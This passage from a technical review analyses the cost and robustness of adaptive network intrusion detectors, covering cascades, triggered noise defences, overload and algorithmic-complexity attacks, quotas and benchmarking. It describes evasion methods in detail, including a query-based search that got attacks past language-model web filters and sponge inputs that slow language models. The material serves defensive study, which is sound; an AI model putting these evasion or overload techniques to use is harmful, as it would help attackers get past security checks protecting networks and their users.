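Olukola and Rahimi chose the weights that best separated clean flows from adversarial ones. The general weights are 0.16 for entropy, 0.33 for disagreement and 0.50 for distance. If the rescaled distance is 0.5 or less, the program treats the flow as a gradient attack such as PGD and switches to weights of 0.29, 0.45 and 0.25, in the same order. If the distance is larger, it treats the flow as a "distribution shift" attack, which adds random noise or a constant offset to every feature, and uses 0.44, 0.19 and 0.37. A flow with rescaled signals of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.37 with the general weights and 0.44 with the gradient weights.

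In stage 1, all six models classify each flow. The program accepts their majority vote if the ensemble's top probability is above 0.85 and disagreement is below 0.15. In stage 2, it calculates a suspicion score for each remaining flow and accepts the vote if the score is low. In stage 3, it flags the flows that still remain as adversarial and classifies them again, giving more weight to the models that did best against the suspected kind of attack.

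Every flow passes the disagreement test in stage 1 if the program uses the published formula and threshold. With six models and seven classes, disagreement is at most about 0.14, which occurs when each model is certain of a different class. Whether a flow leaves early would then depend only on the ensemble's confidence.

### Why the cascade was slower

Stage 1 settled 76.5% of flows, yet the cascade processed 4,989 flows per second, compared with 6,172 for the version that runs every stage on every flow. To handle 100,000 flows per second, an operator would need 21 copies of the cascade or 17 copies of the other version.

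All six models run before any flow can leave the cascade, so it skips only the later stages. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the slowdown to the routing logic it adds. They designed the cascade mainly to avoid calculating Mahalanobis distances, but with 77 features each distance needs only about 6,000 multiplications, which would take 0.6 µs on a core that performs 10 billion per second. Skipping this calculation for three-quarters of flows saves less than half a microsecond per flow on average. The full system took 162 µs per flow, and the cascade took 38 µs longer.

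If the first stage used a single model that could settle the same 76.5% of flows in 10 µs, the mean time would be $10 + 0.235 \times 162 \approx 48$ µs, and five copies would be enough. But with only one model, the first stage would lose disagreement between models as one of the three signals.

### What AMDS caught

Averaged over seven attacks, AMDS was 84.8% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the same kind of ensemble after PGD adversarial training. Its F1 score was 71.7%, compared with 62.7%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from the attack that adds random noise to every feature, against which AMDS scored 83.8% and the adversarially trained ensemble 53.4%. Over the other six attacks, AMDS averaged 85.0% and the adversarially trained ensemble 84.8%. On the five gradient attacks alone, AMDS was one point worse.

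AMDS also raised more false alarms. The clean test flows all appear to have been benign, so its 96.3% accuracy on them implies a false positive rate of 3.7%, compared with 0.7% for adversarial training. On a network with ten million benign flows a day, these rates would produce 370,000 false alarms instead of 70,000.

On UNSW-NB15, AMDS was 52.7% accurate under attack, slightly below the undefended ensemble's 52.9%. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacks were too strong because this version of the dataset has 190 features instead of 77. When every feature changes by the same amount, the distance a flow moves grows with the square root of the number of features, so it moves 1.57 times as far with 190 features as with 77. When they halved the changes, AMDS beat the undefended ensemble by 0.5 points. However, the undefended ensemble was then only 51.5% accurate, slightly worse than under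 the stronger attacks, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

The detection figures contradict each other. The suspicion score has an AUC of 0.94 for both FGSM and the $L_\infty$ version of PGD, so it should rank most adversarial flows above clean ones. Olukola and Rahimi say they tuned the threshold to flag 10% of clean flows, yet AMDS flagged only 2.4% of FGSM flows and 1.8% of PGD flows, which is less than it would have caught by flagging 10% of all flows at random.

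These figures can't all describe the same score on the same flows. If 10% of clean flows and only 2.4% of adversarial flows exceed the threshold, the AUC can be at most

$$0.1 \times 0.024 + 0.9 \times 1 \approx 0.90 .$$

The detection rates may be low because most adversarial flows left at stage 1, before the program calculated their scores. A very effective attack makes the ensemble confident in the wrong answer, and a cascade that relies on confidence passes the flow without further checks. The low detection rates did little damage in this test because FGSM and PGD hardly affected the ensemble, which was about 96% accurate against both without a defence.

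Olukola and Rahimi also tried two adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of AMDS. The stronger one succeeded 4.2% of the time. AMDS was 94.4% accurate against it, but the undefended ensemble was 95.8% accurate, and neither attack lowered the suspicion score. The attacks were probably too weak to show how well AMDS would withstand a capable attacker.

### Cascades that do save time

Liu, Shaowang and colleagues (2024) built *ServeFlow*, a cascade whose first stage is much faster than its last. It was used to recognise online services, connected devices and video quality, not to detect attacks. For service recognition, a decision tree classifies each flow from its first packet in 52 µs. If the tree is unsure, a LightGBM model examines the same packet, which takes 139 µs. If that model is also unsure, another LightGBM model waits for the first 10 packets and takes 358 µs.

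About 24% of flows reached the last model. If half of all flows reached the second one, the mean model time would be

$$52 + 0.5 \times 139 + 0.24 \times 358 \approx 207 \text{ µs},$$

or 42% less than running the last model on everything. The measured saving was similar. One worker process handled about 4,300 flows per second, compared with 2,500 for a version that used only the last model. The F1 score fell slightly, from 0.973 to 0.964.

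The effect on latency was larger, because deciding early avoids waiting for more packets. ServeFlow classified 76.3% of flows in under 16 ms, with a median of about 11 ms. The mean was 372 ms, so the other flows took about 1.5 seconds on average.

Sending more flows to the slower models did not always improve accuracy, because those models sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. Even when Liu and colleagues used the true labels to choose which flows to pass on, accuracy was best with only 17% going to the second model and 7% to the third.

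The ServeFlow paper includes no evasion tests. The sender writes the header of the first packet, so an attacker who copies the header options of an ordinary browser might get a confident benign verdict before sending anything else.

*FastFlow* (2025) also classifies each flow from as few packets as possible. The researchers ran it for a week in November 2024 on a copy of a university's internet traffic, using one eight-core server with two 10 Gb/s interfaces. It was more than 99% accurate for video conferencing and more than 95% for email, but these applications have predictable first packets and their traffic was not disguised to avoid detection.

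### Leaving a network early

Engineers can also build a cascade inside a single neural network. *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks* (2021) describes networks with small extra classifiers, called exit heads, at several depths. The network returns the first answer that meets a set criterion, such as a minimum confidence. If a flow continues to deeper layers, the network reuses what it has already computed, so only the exit heads add work.

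Suppose the full network takes 100 µs per flow. An exit head placed after the first 30 µs takes another 5 µs to run, and 20% of flows continue past it. The mean time per flow is then $30 + 5 + 0.2 \times 70 = 49$ µs.

A second exit head placed 60 µs into the network would add 5 µs for the 20% of flows that reach it, or 1 µs per flow on average. It saves 40 µs for each flow that exits there, so 2.5% of all flows must do so for it to break even. *SIPA* (2020) warns that choosing many exit positions may not make a network faster, and that larger exit heads predict better but take longer.

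Meghdouri, Bachl and Zseby (2020) applied this design to intrusion detection in *EagerNet*. On two datasets, their network classified most samples without evaluating every layer, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. They aimed to save computation, but early exits may make evasion easier, because an attacker only has to make the first exit head confident that a flow is benign.

Early exits and cascades both need a first stage whose confidence matches how often it is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues that the approach depends on this, because an overconfident first stage keeps cases it can't handle.

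A detector's confidence can stop matching its accuracy when traffic changes. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) tested several detectors on a later day of traffic that included an attack family absent from training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method. A threshold that worked well before such a change could let many attacks through afterwards.

Santillana also placed Suricata, a signature-based detector with 52,674 rules, in front of a small neural network. The rules identified only 0.2% to 2.2% of the attacks in the original packet captures, and they can't clear a flow as benign. Nearly all traffic must therefore still go through the neural network, which took about 0.7 to 1.7 ms per event. With $q$ this close to 1, the first stage adds its own processing time and saves almost no time in the second. At these speeds, the neural network would need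 roughly 90 to 220 cores to handle the busy 100 Gb/s link with 127,750 flows per second.

### Attacks the cheap check has not seen

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how many attacks of an unfamiliar kind a lightweight first stage misses. They left one family of web attacks out of training at a time and allowed each detector to escalate 5% of benign requests. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker requests files outside the folder a website is meant to serve.

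ModernBERT, a small language model, escalated 99.8% of traversal attacks when it had trained on that family, but only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, when it had not. Without that training, it also rated 37% to 60% of the attacks as less than 5% likely to be malicious, so an operator who relied on these estimates would have let them through.

The researchers then put a lightweight filter in front of Jev, a commercial model that takes about 300 ms per request, most of it network delay. The filter forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic, and Jev selected which of those requests to send for a deep check. Running Jev on all traffic, at ten million requests a day, would cost about $93,000 a year, so the filter would save roughly $75,000 a year. The table shows the share of attacks that still reached the deep check.

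| Filter in front of Jev | Path traversal, unfamiliar to the filter | Exploits from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| OWASP Core Rule Set | 97% | 73% |
| ModernBERT | 79% | Not reported |
| Model using short character sequences | 19% | Not reported |

The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of hand-written rules for web firewalls. It does not depend on training data, so it did well on the unfamiliar traversal attacks. It did badly on recent exploits that bypass a login, because those requests often look like ordinary use. None of these attackers had tried to fool the filter, so it could miss more attacks when attackers do try.

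### Adding noise when someone probes

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a triggered defence called Adaptive Feature Poisoning. It is meant to confuse an attacker who sends slightly different flows and infers the detector's behaviour from its decisions or indirect signs such as response time.

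The program first records normal values for traffic features, such as duration and bytes per second, and for the system, such as processor use and response time. It then looks for a change point, a moment when the system's measurements shift to a new level. It uses binary segmentation, which tries each place to cut the series in two and keeps the cut that best separates the levels. If response times are 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.6 ms, the best cut comes after the third value.

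If the shift is large enough, the program compares recent traffic with the normal profile and gives each feature $i$ a score $\delta_i$ for how far it has moved. It then adds random noise to the feature before the detector classifies the flow:

$$x_i' = x_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon_i, \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\delta_i .$$

The more an attacker varies a feature, the more noise the program adds to it. A packet size of 600 bytes might reach the detector as 603. The detector may then classify a flow close to the decision boundary differently on different attempts, and the attacker can't tell whether the noise or their own change caused the difference.

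Ennaji and colleagues tested the defence with a random forest on 1,314,720 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The defence triggered on only 100 of them and added at most 5.95% to the running time, or about 0.2 µs per flow. The table gives the results under three attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attack recall without defence | Attack recall with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
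| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary search (100 flows) | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1% |

With the defence, accuracy rose but attack recall fell every time. Under silent probing, the defended detector's accuracy was 89.06%, the same as it would get by labelling every flow benign, since 143,849 of the 1,314,720 flows were attacks. It detected about 4,300 attacks, compared with about 26,000 without the defence. Accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from more than 75,000 to about 4,300.

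Ennaji and colleagues interpret this more favourably. They argue that the noise breaks the attacker's feedback loop and that the few attacks still detected are valuable, because misled attackers become overconfident, take bigger risks and reveal themselves. That may happen, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would require comparing how many probes an attacker needs, or how often later attacks succeed, with and without the noise. Ennaji and colleagues also say that recall improved under the boundary attack, but it fell from 10% to 1% in their own figures.

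The low overhead and the change in accuracy probably come from different versions of the defence. Accuracy under silent probing rose by 3.8 points, which requires at least 50,000 changed decisions, but adding noise to 100 flows can change at most 100 decisions. When the defence triggered on only 100 flows, accuracy was 99.25%, the same as for the undefended detector on unaltered traffic. The evidence therefore shows that a rarely triggered defence adds little overhead, but not that it protects the detector.

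The trigger can also fail. An attacker who probes slowly may never cause a visible shift, while a morning rush can raise response times when nobody is attacking. An attacker might also set off a resource-intensive defence on purpose.

### Switching among models

A detector can also confuse an attacker by choosing one of several models at random for each flow. Each decision still takes only one model run, although all the models have to stay in memory. As with an ensemble, this helps only if the models have different weaknesses.

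Experiments with Jev suggest that attacks edited to evade one model can fail against another. Kisielewicz and colleagues wrote a search program that edited an attack, scored it with Jev and kept the edits that lowered the score. The program got 43% of attacks past Jev within 300 queries. Only 5% of the successful requests also evaded Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare.

Suppose a detector chose between Jev and Clef at random. A request that always evaded Jev and had a 5% chance of evading Clef would get through about 53% of the time, so an attacker would need about two attempts on average. Running both models and escalating whatever either one flags would stop 95% of such requests, but it would double the number of model runs and escalate more benign traffic. An attacker could also search for requests that evade both.

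Random variation within one model has a similar effect. Jev can give different answers to the same request. When the researchers repeated the requests that had evaded it, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. Clef gave the same answer every time, so the requests that had evaded it always did so again. An attacker can keep repeating a request until Jev lets it through, but each escalated copy goes to the deep check, which gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

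AMDS comes close to switching in its last stage. It weights each model by the cube of its accuracy against the suspected kind of attack, so a model that is 90% accurate counts 3.4 times as much as one that is 60% accurate. This saves no time because all six models have already run. AMDS identifies the kind of attack from the Mahalanobis distance alone, so it could calculate the distance first and run only the best one or two models. Olukola and Rahimi did not try this, and running so few models would lose most of the disagreement signal.

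### Blocking repeated probes

An attacker who works by trial and error needs many attempts, so an operator can count each sender's attempts and block any sender that makes too many. Counting takes little more than a table lookup per flow. The search program got only 19% of attacks past Jev within 100 queries, so a limit of 100 would have more than halved its success.

Blocking doesn't make up for a fragile model, though. Two other models in the same tests, Clef-flash and Qwen2.5-7B, had escalated many of the unmodified attacks, but the search got every one of those past them, after a median of 7 queries. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block many ordinary users.

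An attacker can also divide the probes among many addresses. NetMasquerade, the attack that imitates benign traffic, usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes, so an attacker with 200 addresses would send at most 10 from each. The defender would have to recognise that the probes resemble one another, which takes more work than counting them. A limit on probes also does not affect an attacker who practises on a public model or a substitute and sends only the finished attack.

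Hiding the detector's decisions makes each probe less useful to an attacker. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a tester that adapted each request based on what the company's firewall had blocked or passed. The tester found gaps in detection, and Cloudflare notes that a fixed list of test requests might have missed some variations.

### Cloudflare's Adaptive Intelligence

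In August 2026, Cloudflare launched Adaptive Intelligence, a bot detector designed to keep changing and to give attackers less feedback. *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (Pope, 2026) describes three components. Only the first, a model that retrains continuously on live traffic instead of at scheduled releases, was available at launch.

The second component will generate narrow, "disposable" rules against particular attacks, then deploy and retire them at random intervals. An attacker who works out one of these rules may find it no longer applies. The third will learn from customer reports that the detector scored a real visitor incorrectly.

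According to Pope, the detector can also recognise a bot without visibly reacting, so the attacker gets no feedback and keeps using a method that Cloudflare can already detect. However, this presumably lets the bot continue for a while.

Cloudflare claims that Adaptive Intelligence makes attacks too slow and costly to be worthwhile, and that no other bot detector works this way. The design addresses a real weakness of fixed detectors, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works. Pope gives no detection rate, false positive rate or running time, and describes no test against an attacker who adapts to the system. Retraining on live traffic also exposes the model to poisoning. SiliconANGLE reported that the company did not disclose the price.

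Most of the extra computation is for training, but some is for processing live traffic. Before a new version replaces the current one, it runs in shadow mode, where it scores the same requests without affecting visitors. Engineers compare the two and reject the new version if it would score real people worse.

In an earlier account of its bot detection, Cloudflare set a limit of 100 µs on the delay added to each request. Shadow scoring need not delay requests, because visitors don't have to wait for the shadow model's score, but it still uses processor time. Pope says the company analyses more than a trillion requests a day for signs of automated abuse. If the shadow model took 46 µs per request, as estimated earlier for Cloudflare's bot models, scoring a trillion requests a day would keep about 530 cores busy. Scoring a random 1% would need only five or six.

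## Can an attacker overload a defence that adapts?

Cascades and triggered defences save time because most flows need little work. But the sender of a flow influences how much work it needs, so an attacker who sends enough flows that are hard to classify can use up the detector's time.

### How little hostile traffic is enough

Suppose a detector runs a 20 µs check on every flow and a further 500 µs check on 5% of them. The mean time is 45 µs per flow, so one core can process 22,222 flows per second. If hostile traffic raises the share of flows that get the second check to 30%, the mean rises to 170 µs and capacity falls to 5,882 flows per second. If 10,000 flows arrive each second, the core is busy 45% of the time before the attack but can't process 41% of the flows during it.

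An attacker can also add hostile flows to the existing traffic. Each flow that escalates takes 520 µs to process, so about 1,060 of them per second would use up the core's spare time. Ordinary flows would have to exceed 12,000 per second to do the same.

Flows that cause overload may also be easier to make than evasive ones, because they only need to get a low-confidence result from the detector and don't have to carry a working attack. An evasive flow has to be classified as benign with high confidence, and its attack must still work.

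An intruder can benefit directly from setting off a triggered defence. For example, the noise that Adaptive Feature Poisoning adds lowered attack recall in every test.

### Two attacks on rule-based detectors

This weakness is older than machine-learning detectors. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, studied Bro, an open-source detector now called Zeek. Bro tracked port scans in a hash table, which spreads its entries over many short lists so that each search is quick. A simple formula assigned each packet to a list based on its source address and port number. An attacker who knew the formula could send packets that all went into the same list, so that Bro had to search a very long list for each new packet.

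On the researchers' test machine, this cut Bro's speed from about 1,200 packets per second to 24. An attack at 16 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem, made Bro drop up to 71% of its traffic. An ordinary flood needed about 400 kilobits per second to overwhelm the same machine.

The losses came in cycles. Bro fell behind until the operating system's buffers filled, and the operating system then dropped nearly all new packets while Bro worked through its backlog. Bro would miss an intrusion that arrived during one of these gaps.

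Crosby and Wallach propose choosing the formula at random, using a secret key, so that an attacker can't predict which packets will share a list. Their version processed 33 MB per second from main memory, compared with 50 MB for a simple formula like Bro's. Because this step is only a small part of a detector's work, the whole system would slow down much less than this step does.

Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, slowed down Snort, a widely used signature-based detector. A Snort rule can require several patterns to appear in a packet, and each pattern may appear in many places. Snort tried combinations of these places until the rule matched or it had tried them all. If three patterns each appear 100 times and the rule never matches, there are a million combinations to try. Snort took 1.5 million times as long per byte to process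 the worst attack as it did to process average traffic. About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree.

The researchers then used slow packets to hide real intrusions. They made 300 attempts to exploit a web server over five minutes, and Snort detected all of them when there was no other activity. When they also sent two slow packets a minute, Snort detected about 220. With one slow packet every three seconds, or 4 kilobits per second, it detected none.

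Their remedy, memoisation, records which patterns Snort has already tried at which positions, so it never repeats a search that is bound to fail. This limited the slowdown to a factor of 8.5 and restored detection of all 300 attempts, while using less than 0.1% more memory. CIRCL's *CVE-2006-6931 (GCVE-0-2006-6931)* (2007), a public vulnerability record, lists Snort versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

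Both remedies remove wasted work, so they don't weaken detection. A cascade is harder to fix this way because its deep check is useful.

### Slowing down neural networks

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked early-exit networks by making small changes to images. The changes kept the networks' confidence low and removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of exiting early. The researchers also report that the attack increased latency by 1.5 to 5 times when the network was split between a small device and the cloud.

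Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, explain that this range compares the added delay with the roughly 2 ms the attacker spends altering each image, rather than with normal latency. Latency rose from 0.5 ms in normal operation to about 11 ms under attack on one dataset, a 22-fold increase, but only from 7.4 ms to about 11 ms on another. The second network probably gained little from early exits, so the attack could slow it less.

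Shumailov and colleagues introduced an attack that doesn't need an early exit. It uses sponge examples, inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that these increased both by about 30 times on language models, and that a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about 1 ms to several seconds. Most of the effect came from making the models process or generate more tokens. On image classifiers, a later study found that energy use rose by at most about 3%.

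Flow classifiers are probably closer to the image case. Every flow record has the same number of features, so a small neural network or a shallow tree does nearly the same amount of computation on each one. A language model that reads whole web requests is more exposed to overload, because the sender decides how long each request is.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a cascade. In its system, a small image classifier on a device answers when confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The small model takes 1.3 ms and the large one 27.4 ms. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who made random changes and could see only where each image went still raised the share to 88.5%.

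The researchers used these results and the measured processing times to simulate a load of 50 requests per second. When half of the requests were hostile, the mean computing time per hostile request only doubled, but the p99 latency of benign requests that reached the cloud rose from 166 ms to 1,737 ms. A limit on requests per second would not have prevented this, because the request rate did not change. The tenfold increase depends on the cloud server having little spare capacity, which is consistent with the queue formula. When 40% of requests were hostile, the p99 was about half as high as at 50%.

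Cleaning the images first did not help. Gu and colleagues tried 12 settings, including compression, added noise and filtering. Once the attacker accounted for the cleaning, at least 99.8% of the images went to the cloud under every setting.

An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. About 46% of the unaltered images already went to the cloud, so someone who knew which ones could send those. A network attacker could collect flows that a substitute detector classifies with low confidence and replay similar ones, but may not be able to tell whether the real detector escalated them. A 26 ms difference might show up in response times, but a 500 µs check would be hard to notice among ordinary network delays.

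### Evidence from traffic classifiers

There is less direct evidence on network traffic. *immUNITY* (Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested NetBeacon, the tree-based detector for programmable switches, which stores information about each flow in the switch's small memory. Even at modest traffic rates, this memory became overloaded and NetBeacon fell back on a less accurate model that examines single packets. Nobody was trying to overload it, but the result suggests that an attacker could weaken detection by opening many connections.

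Wei and colleagues also show that suspicious traffic may be common even without an attack designed to overload the defence. In 15 minutes of traffic from a Japanese internet backbone in December 2024, 71% of the flows they analysed were scans. If the example cascade escalated all of these, its mean time per flow would be about 375 µs and it could process only about 2,700 flows per second. A company's internal network should have far fewer scans, but an operator needs to measure the share of flows that escalate before assuming it is 5%.

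How much an attacker can slow a defence also depends on its design. In the ServeFlow cascade, the mean model time was about 207 µs per flow. If an attacker forced every flow through to the last model, the mean would rise to $52 + 139 + 358 = 549$ µs, or 2.7 times as long. In the 20 µs and 500 µs example, the worst case is 11.6 times the mean. An attacker can slow AMDS less, because it already runs all six of its models on every flow.

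### What happens when a detector can't keep up

A server can take much longer to recover from a flood than the flood lasted. In *Attack Mitigation in Gateways of Pervasive Systems*, Gelenbe and Nasereddin (2025) flooded a server whose machine-learning detector took about 3 ms per packet. After a ten-second flood, about 153,667 packets were waiting, and the server needed around 15 minutes to return to normal. Processing that backlog at 3 ms per packet should have taken less than 8 minutes, so other work probably slowed the server as well.

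Real buffers eventually fill up, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to traffic the system has no time to check. A fail-open system lets it through, while a fail-closed system blocks it. A detector that works on a copy of the traffic always fails open because it can't hold packets back.

| What happens at saturation | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A detector on a copy of the traffic loses packets | An intruder, who gets in without an alert | The company, which may not know that anything is missing |
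| An inline detector fails open | An intruder, whose traffic goes through unchecked | The company, though users notice nothing |
| An inline detector fails closed | Someone who wants to cause an outage | Legitimate users, whose connections fail |
| An inline detector drops packets at random | Mainly someone who wants to disrupt the service | Everyone, because senders have to retransmit |

An operator can let a public website fail open if an outage would do more harm than a few unchecked requests, and make an administrator's login page fail closed because few people use it and a break-in could be disastrous. The operator can also record which flows went unchecked so that a slower detector can examine them later.

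Random packet loss also hides some attacks better than others. A detector that loses 71% of packets will probably miss an exploit that fits into one packet, but it will still receive about 290 packets from a scan of 1,000.

### Quotas, and how attackers use them up

A quota limits how many flows can go to the deep check. Gu and colleagues gave each source up to five tokens, refilled at 0.69 per second, and each request to the cloud used one. They also tried giving authenticated users priority, reserving part of the queue for them, and adding a global quota shared by all unauthenticated users. Requests over a quota got the small model's answer instead.

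The table covers two cases with the same total request rate. Either 25 hostile sources each send the cloud one request per second, or 250 each send one every ten seconds. The last two columns are for 250 sources.

| Defence | p99, authenticated users, 25 hostile sources | p99, authenticated users, 250 hostile sources | p99, all benign users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
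| None | 1,736 ms | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Quota per source | 252 ms | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Quota per source, priority and reserved space | 75 ms | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All of these and a global quota | 72 ms | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-source quota worked against 25 sources but failed against 250, because each of the 250 stayed below its limit. Giving authenticated users priority protected them but made everyone else wait much longer. The global quota kept delays short for all benign users whose requests reached the cloud, but only by refusing more than half of the legitimate unauthenticated requests. The researchers estimate that this lowered accuracy for benign users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

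An attacker can exhaust a global quota on deep checks. If the example detector limits itself to 500 deep checks per second, which is what it needs for 10,000 ordinary flows, it never falls behind. But if an attacker raises the number of doubtful flows to 3,000 per second, each has only a one-in-six chance of a deep check. If the deep check catches 95% of the attacks it examines and the detector lets unchecked doubtful flows through, recall on doubtful attacks falls from 95% to about 16%. If the detector blocks the unchecked flows instead, it cuts off five in six doubtful but legitimate flows.

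Choosing the most suspicious flows first doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can send decoys that look more suspicious than the real intrusion. Quotas per source also work less well for networks than for accounts, because many users can share one public address, so a single infected computer can use up the quota for a whole office.

### Deadlines and load shedding

With a deadline, a detector stops any check that takes too long and uses an answer that needs less computation. Crosby and Wallach found an early example in a DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites. The server stopped searching a list after 100 entries and treated the item as missing. That only meant another lookup, but a wrong answer from a detector can mean a missed attack. Earlier detectors sometimes aborted slow jobs or restarted, and Smith and colleagues object that this causes periodic lapses in detection.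 An attacker can put the intrusion in the flow that runs out of time.

With a 200 µs limit on the deep check, the example detector could process 12,500 flows per second even if 30% of them escalated. Such deadlines work best when an unfinished check is still useful. A majority vote over noisy copies could count the votes collected by the deadline, although the result would be less reliable. A diffusion model stopped halfway would leave a record still full of noise.

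Load shedding skips some work altogether. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a traffic-camera system passed far more objects to its later models. Throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. Limiting the buffers between the models restored the speed, but the system silently discarded 96.7% of the detections.

Gelenbe and Nasereddin's system sheds packets more deliberately, checking 20 at a time. If most of them belong to an attack, it drops them and skips ahead before checking again. During a flood of about 10,000 packets it skipped 127 each time, so the detector examined only about one packet in seven. The detector's queue stayed below 22 packets, but the system also dropped benign packets that arrived during the flood. An attacker who sends most of the traffic can therefore cut off the other devices.

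If a detector has to skip some deep checks, it should choose which flows to skip at random. If each doubtful flow has a one-in-six chance of a deep check, an attack that needs ten such flows has an 84% chance of getting at least one. If the detector always skipped the newest flows when its queue was full, an attacker could fill the queue first and then send all ten without a deep check.

To prevent overload, a limit must apply before the slow step. Gu and colleagues' survey describes a popular object-detection program that limits how many objects it reports, but applies the limit only after the slow filtering step. Similarly, a limit on alerts per minute would reduce the analysts' workload but not the detector's.

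### Paying for the worst case

The simplest protection is to do the same amount of work on every flow, so that an attacker can't increase the work per flow. Single models with a fixed running time already do this, although an attacker can still flood them with traffic. *Think Fast* (2025) found that classical machine-learning detectors slowed down very little under a distributed flood, while two kinds of neural network were slightly more accurate but used more resources.

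An operator can also keep the cascade and buy enough capacity for the worst case. At 10,000 flows per second, the example needs 0.45 of a core normally, 1.7 cores if 30% of flows escalate and 5.2 if all do. This is affordable because the worst case is only 11.6 times the mean. Extra hardware could not have made up for Snort's slowdown of 1.5 million times. Cutting the deep check from 500 µs to 100 µs would reduce the worst case to 1.2 cores.

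But an operator with 5.2 cores to spare could run the deep check on every flow and catch the attacks that the light check misses. The cascade then makes sense mainly if the extra cores can do other work that can wait during an attack, such as log analysis. Renting cloud capacity only when the load rises avoids buying idle hardware, but new servers take time to start, and the attacker can run up the bill.

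## How should speed and robustness be measured together?

A defence can seem fast in an ordinary speed test but overload the detector when an attacker chooses the traffic. It can also seem robust only because it raises more false alarms. Engineers therefore need to measure speed, attack recall and false alarms on the same system in the same configuration. For example, if they certify a smoothed detector using 10,000 noisy copies of each flow, they must also measure its speed with 10,000 copies rather than 11.

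### What "lightweight" leaves out

Researchers often call a detector lightweight because its model quickly classifies a table of ready-made flow records. They run all the rows in one batch and divide the total time by the number of rows. This average leaves out feature extraction and the wait for a batch to fill. It also obscures the slowest decisions and doesn't show how the detector behaves at full load.

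*A-THENA* (2026) timed several detectors on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. Logistic regression took 0.84 ms to classify a flow of 30 packets, but 664.5 ms including feature extraction with CICFlowMeter. A random forest took 30 times as long as logistic regression to classify the flow, but only 4% longer when feature extraction was included.

Even an "end-to-end" time is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware and workload used to measure it. In *DeepWeave* (2026), which describes a detector that combines a neural network with logical rules, assembling packets into flows took 332 µs per flow over 565,525 flows. CICFlowMeter took 664 ms on the Raspberry Pi, about 2,000 times as long. The hardware differed, and much of the 664 ms may have been the fixed overhead of running the program on one short flow.

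### Overhead as a ratio

Two ratios describe what a defence adds:

$$\text{inference overhead} = \frac{t_{\text{defended}}}{t_{\text{undefended}}}, \qquad \text{training overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{defended}}}{T_{\text{undefended}}} .$$

Here $t$ is the processor time per decision and $T$ is the time for one full training run. A ratio of 1 means no extra work. Both systems must run on the same hardware with the same traffic.

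The ratio depends on which steps $t$ includes. In the *DeepWeave* measurements, boosted trees took 23 µs per flow and the new detector took 278 µs, a ratio of 12. Including flow assembly and feature preparation raised the times to 355 and 612 µs, a ratio of 1.7. An operator whose server does all this work should use the 1.7 ratio for planning. If routers already export flow records, the detector's server skips the assembly and the ratio is close to 12.

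A time ratio for a single stage can be misleading, because a slower stage can make the whole system faster. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) reports that grouping flows by session took 2.25 times as long as a simpler method. But the grouping handled 1.04 million flows per second and gave the model 54% fewer inputs to process, so the whole system might well run faster. The researchers had computed the session identifiers before the test.

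The baseline has to be the undefended system. LARAR's 18% training overhead seems small only because the baseline was ordinary adversarial training.

### Testing under load

Engineers should report median (p50) and 99th-percentile (p99) latency at several loads, such as 50%, 80% and 95% of the highest rate the detector can sustain. To find that rate, they can replay realistic traffic faster and faster until the detector starts to lose flows.

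The test program must keep sending flows on schedule even when the detector falls behind. Suppose a detector freezes for one second during a one-minute test at 10,000 flows per second. If the program waits for each answer before sending the next flow, it records only one slow decision, and the p99 latency doesn't change. If it sends flows on schedule instead, it records at least 10,000 delayed flows out of 600,000, and the p99 rises to at least 0.4 seconds.

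A detector with high throughput can still raise alerts late. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) studied detectors that treat machines as points in a graph and their connections as links. It simulated live traffic for 18 pairings of a detector with a dataset. Most kept up with the traffic, but none could raise an alert as events arrived, because each had to collect a batch of events first. The median wait was 40 minutes. On one dataset, Argus could handle five times the normal rate but needed an hour of traffic before it could score anything.

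### False alarms as an operating cost

If a link carries 10,000 benign flows and 10 malicious ones per second, a detector that labels everything benign is 99.9% accurate but detects no attacks. A defence can raise accuracy while lowering attack recall, as Adaptive Feature Poisoning did.

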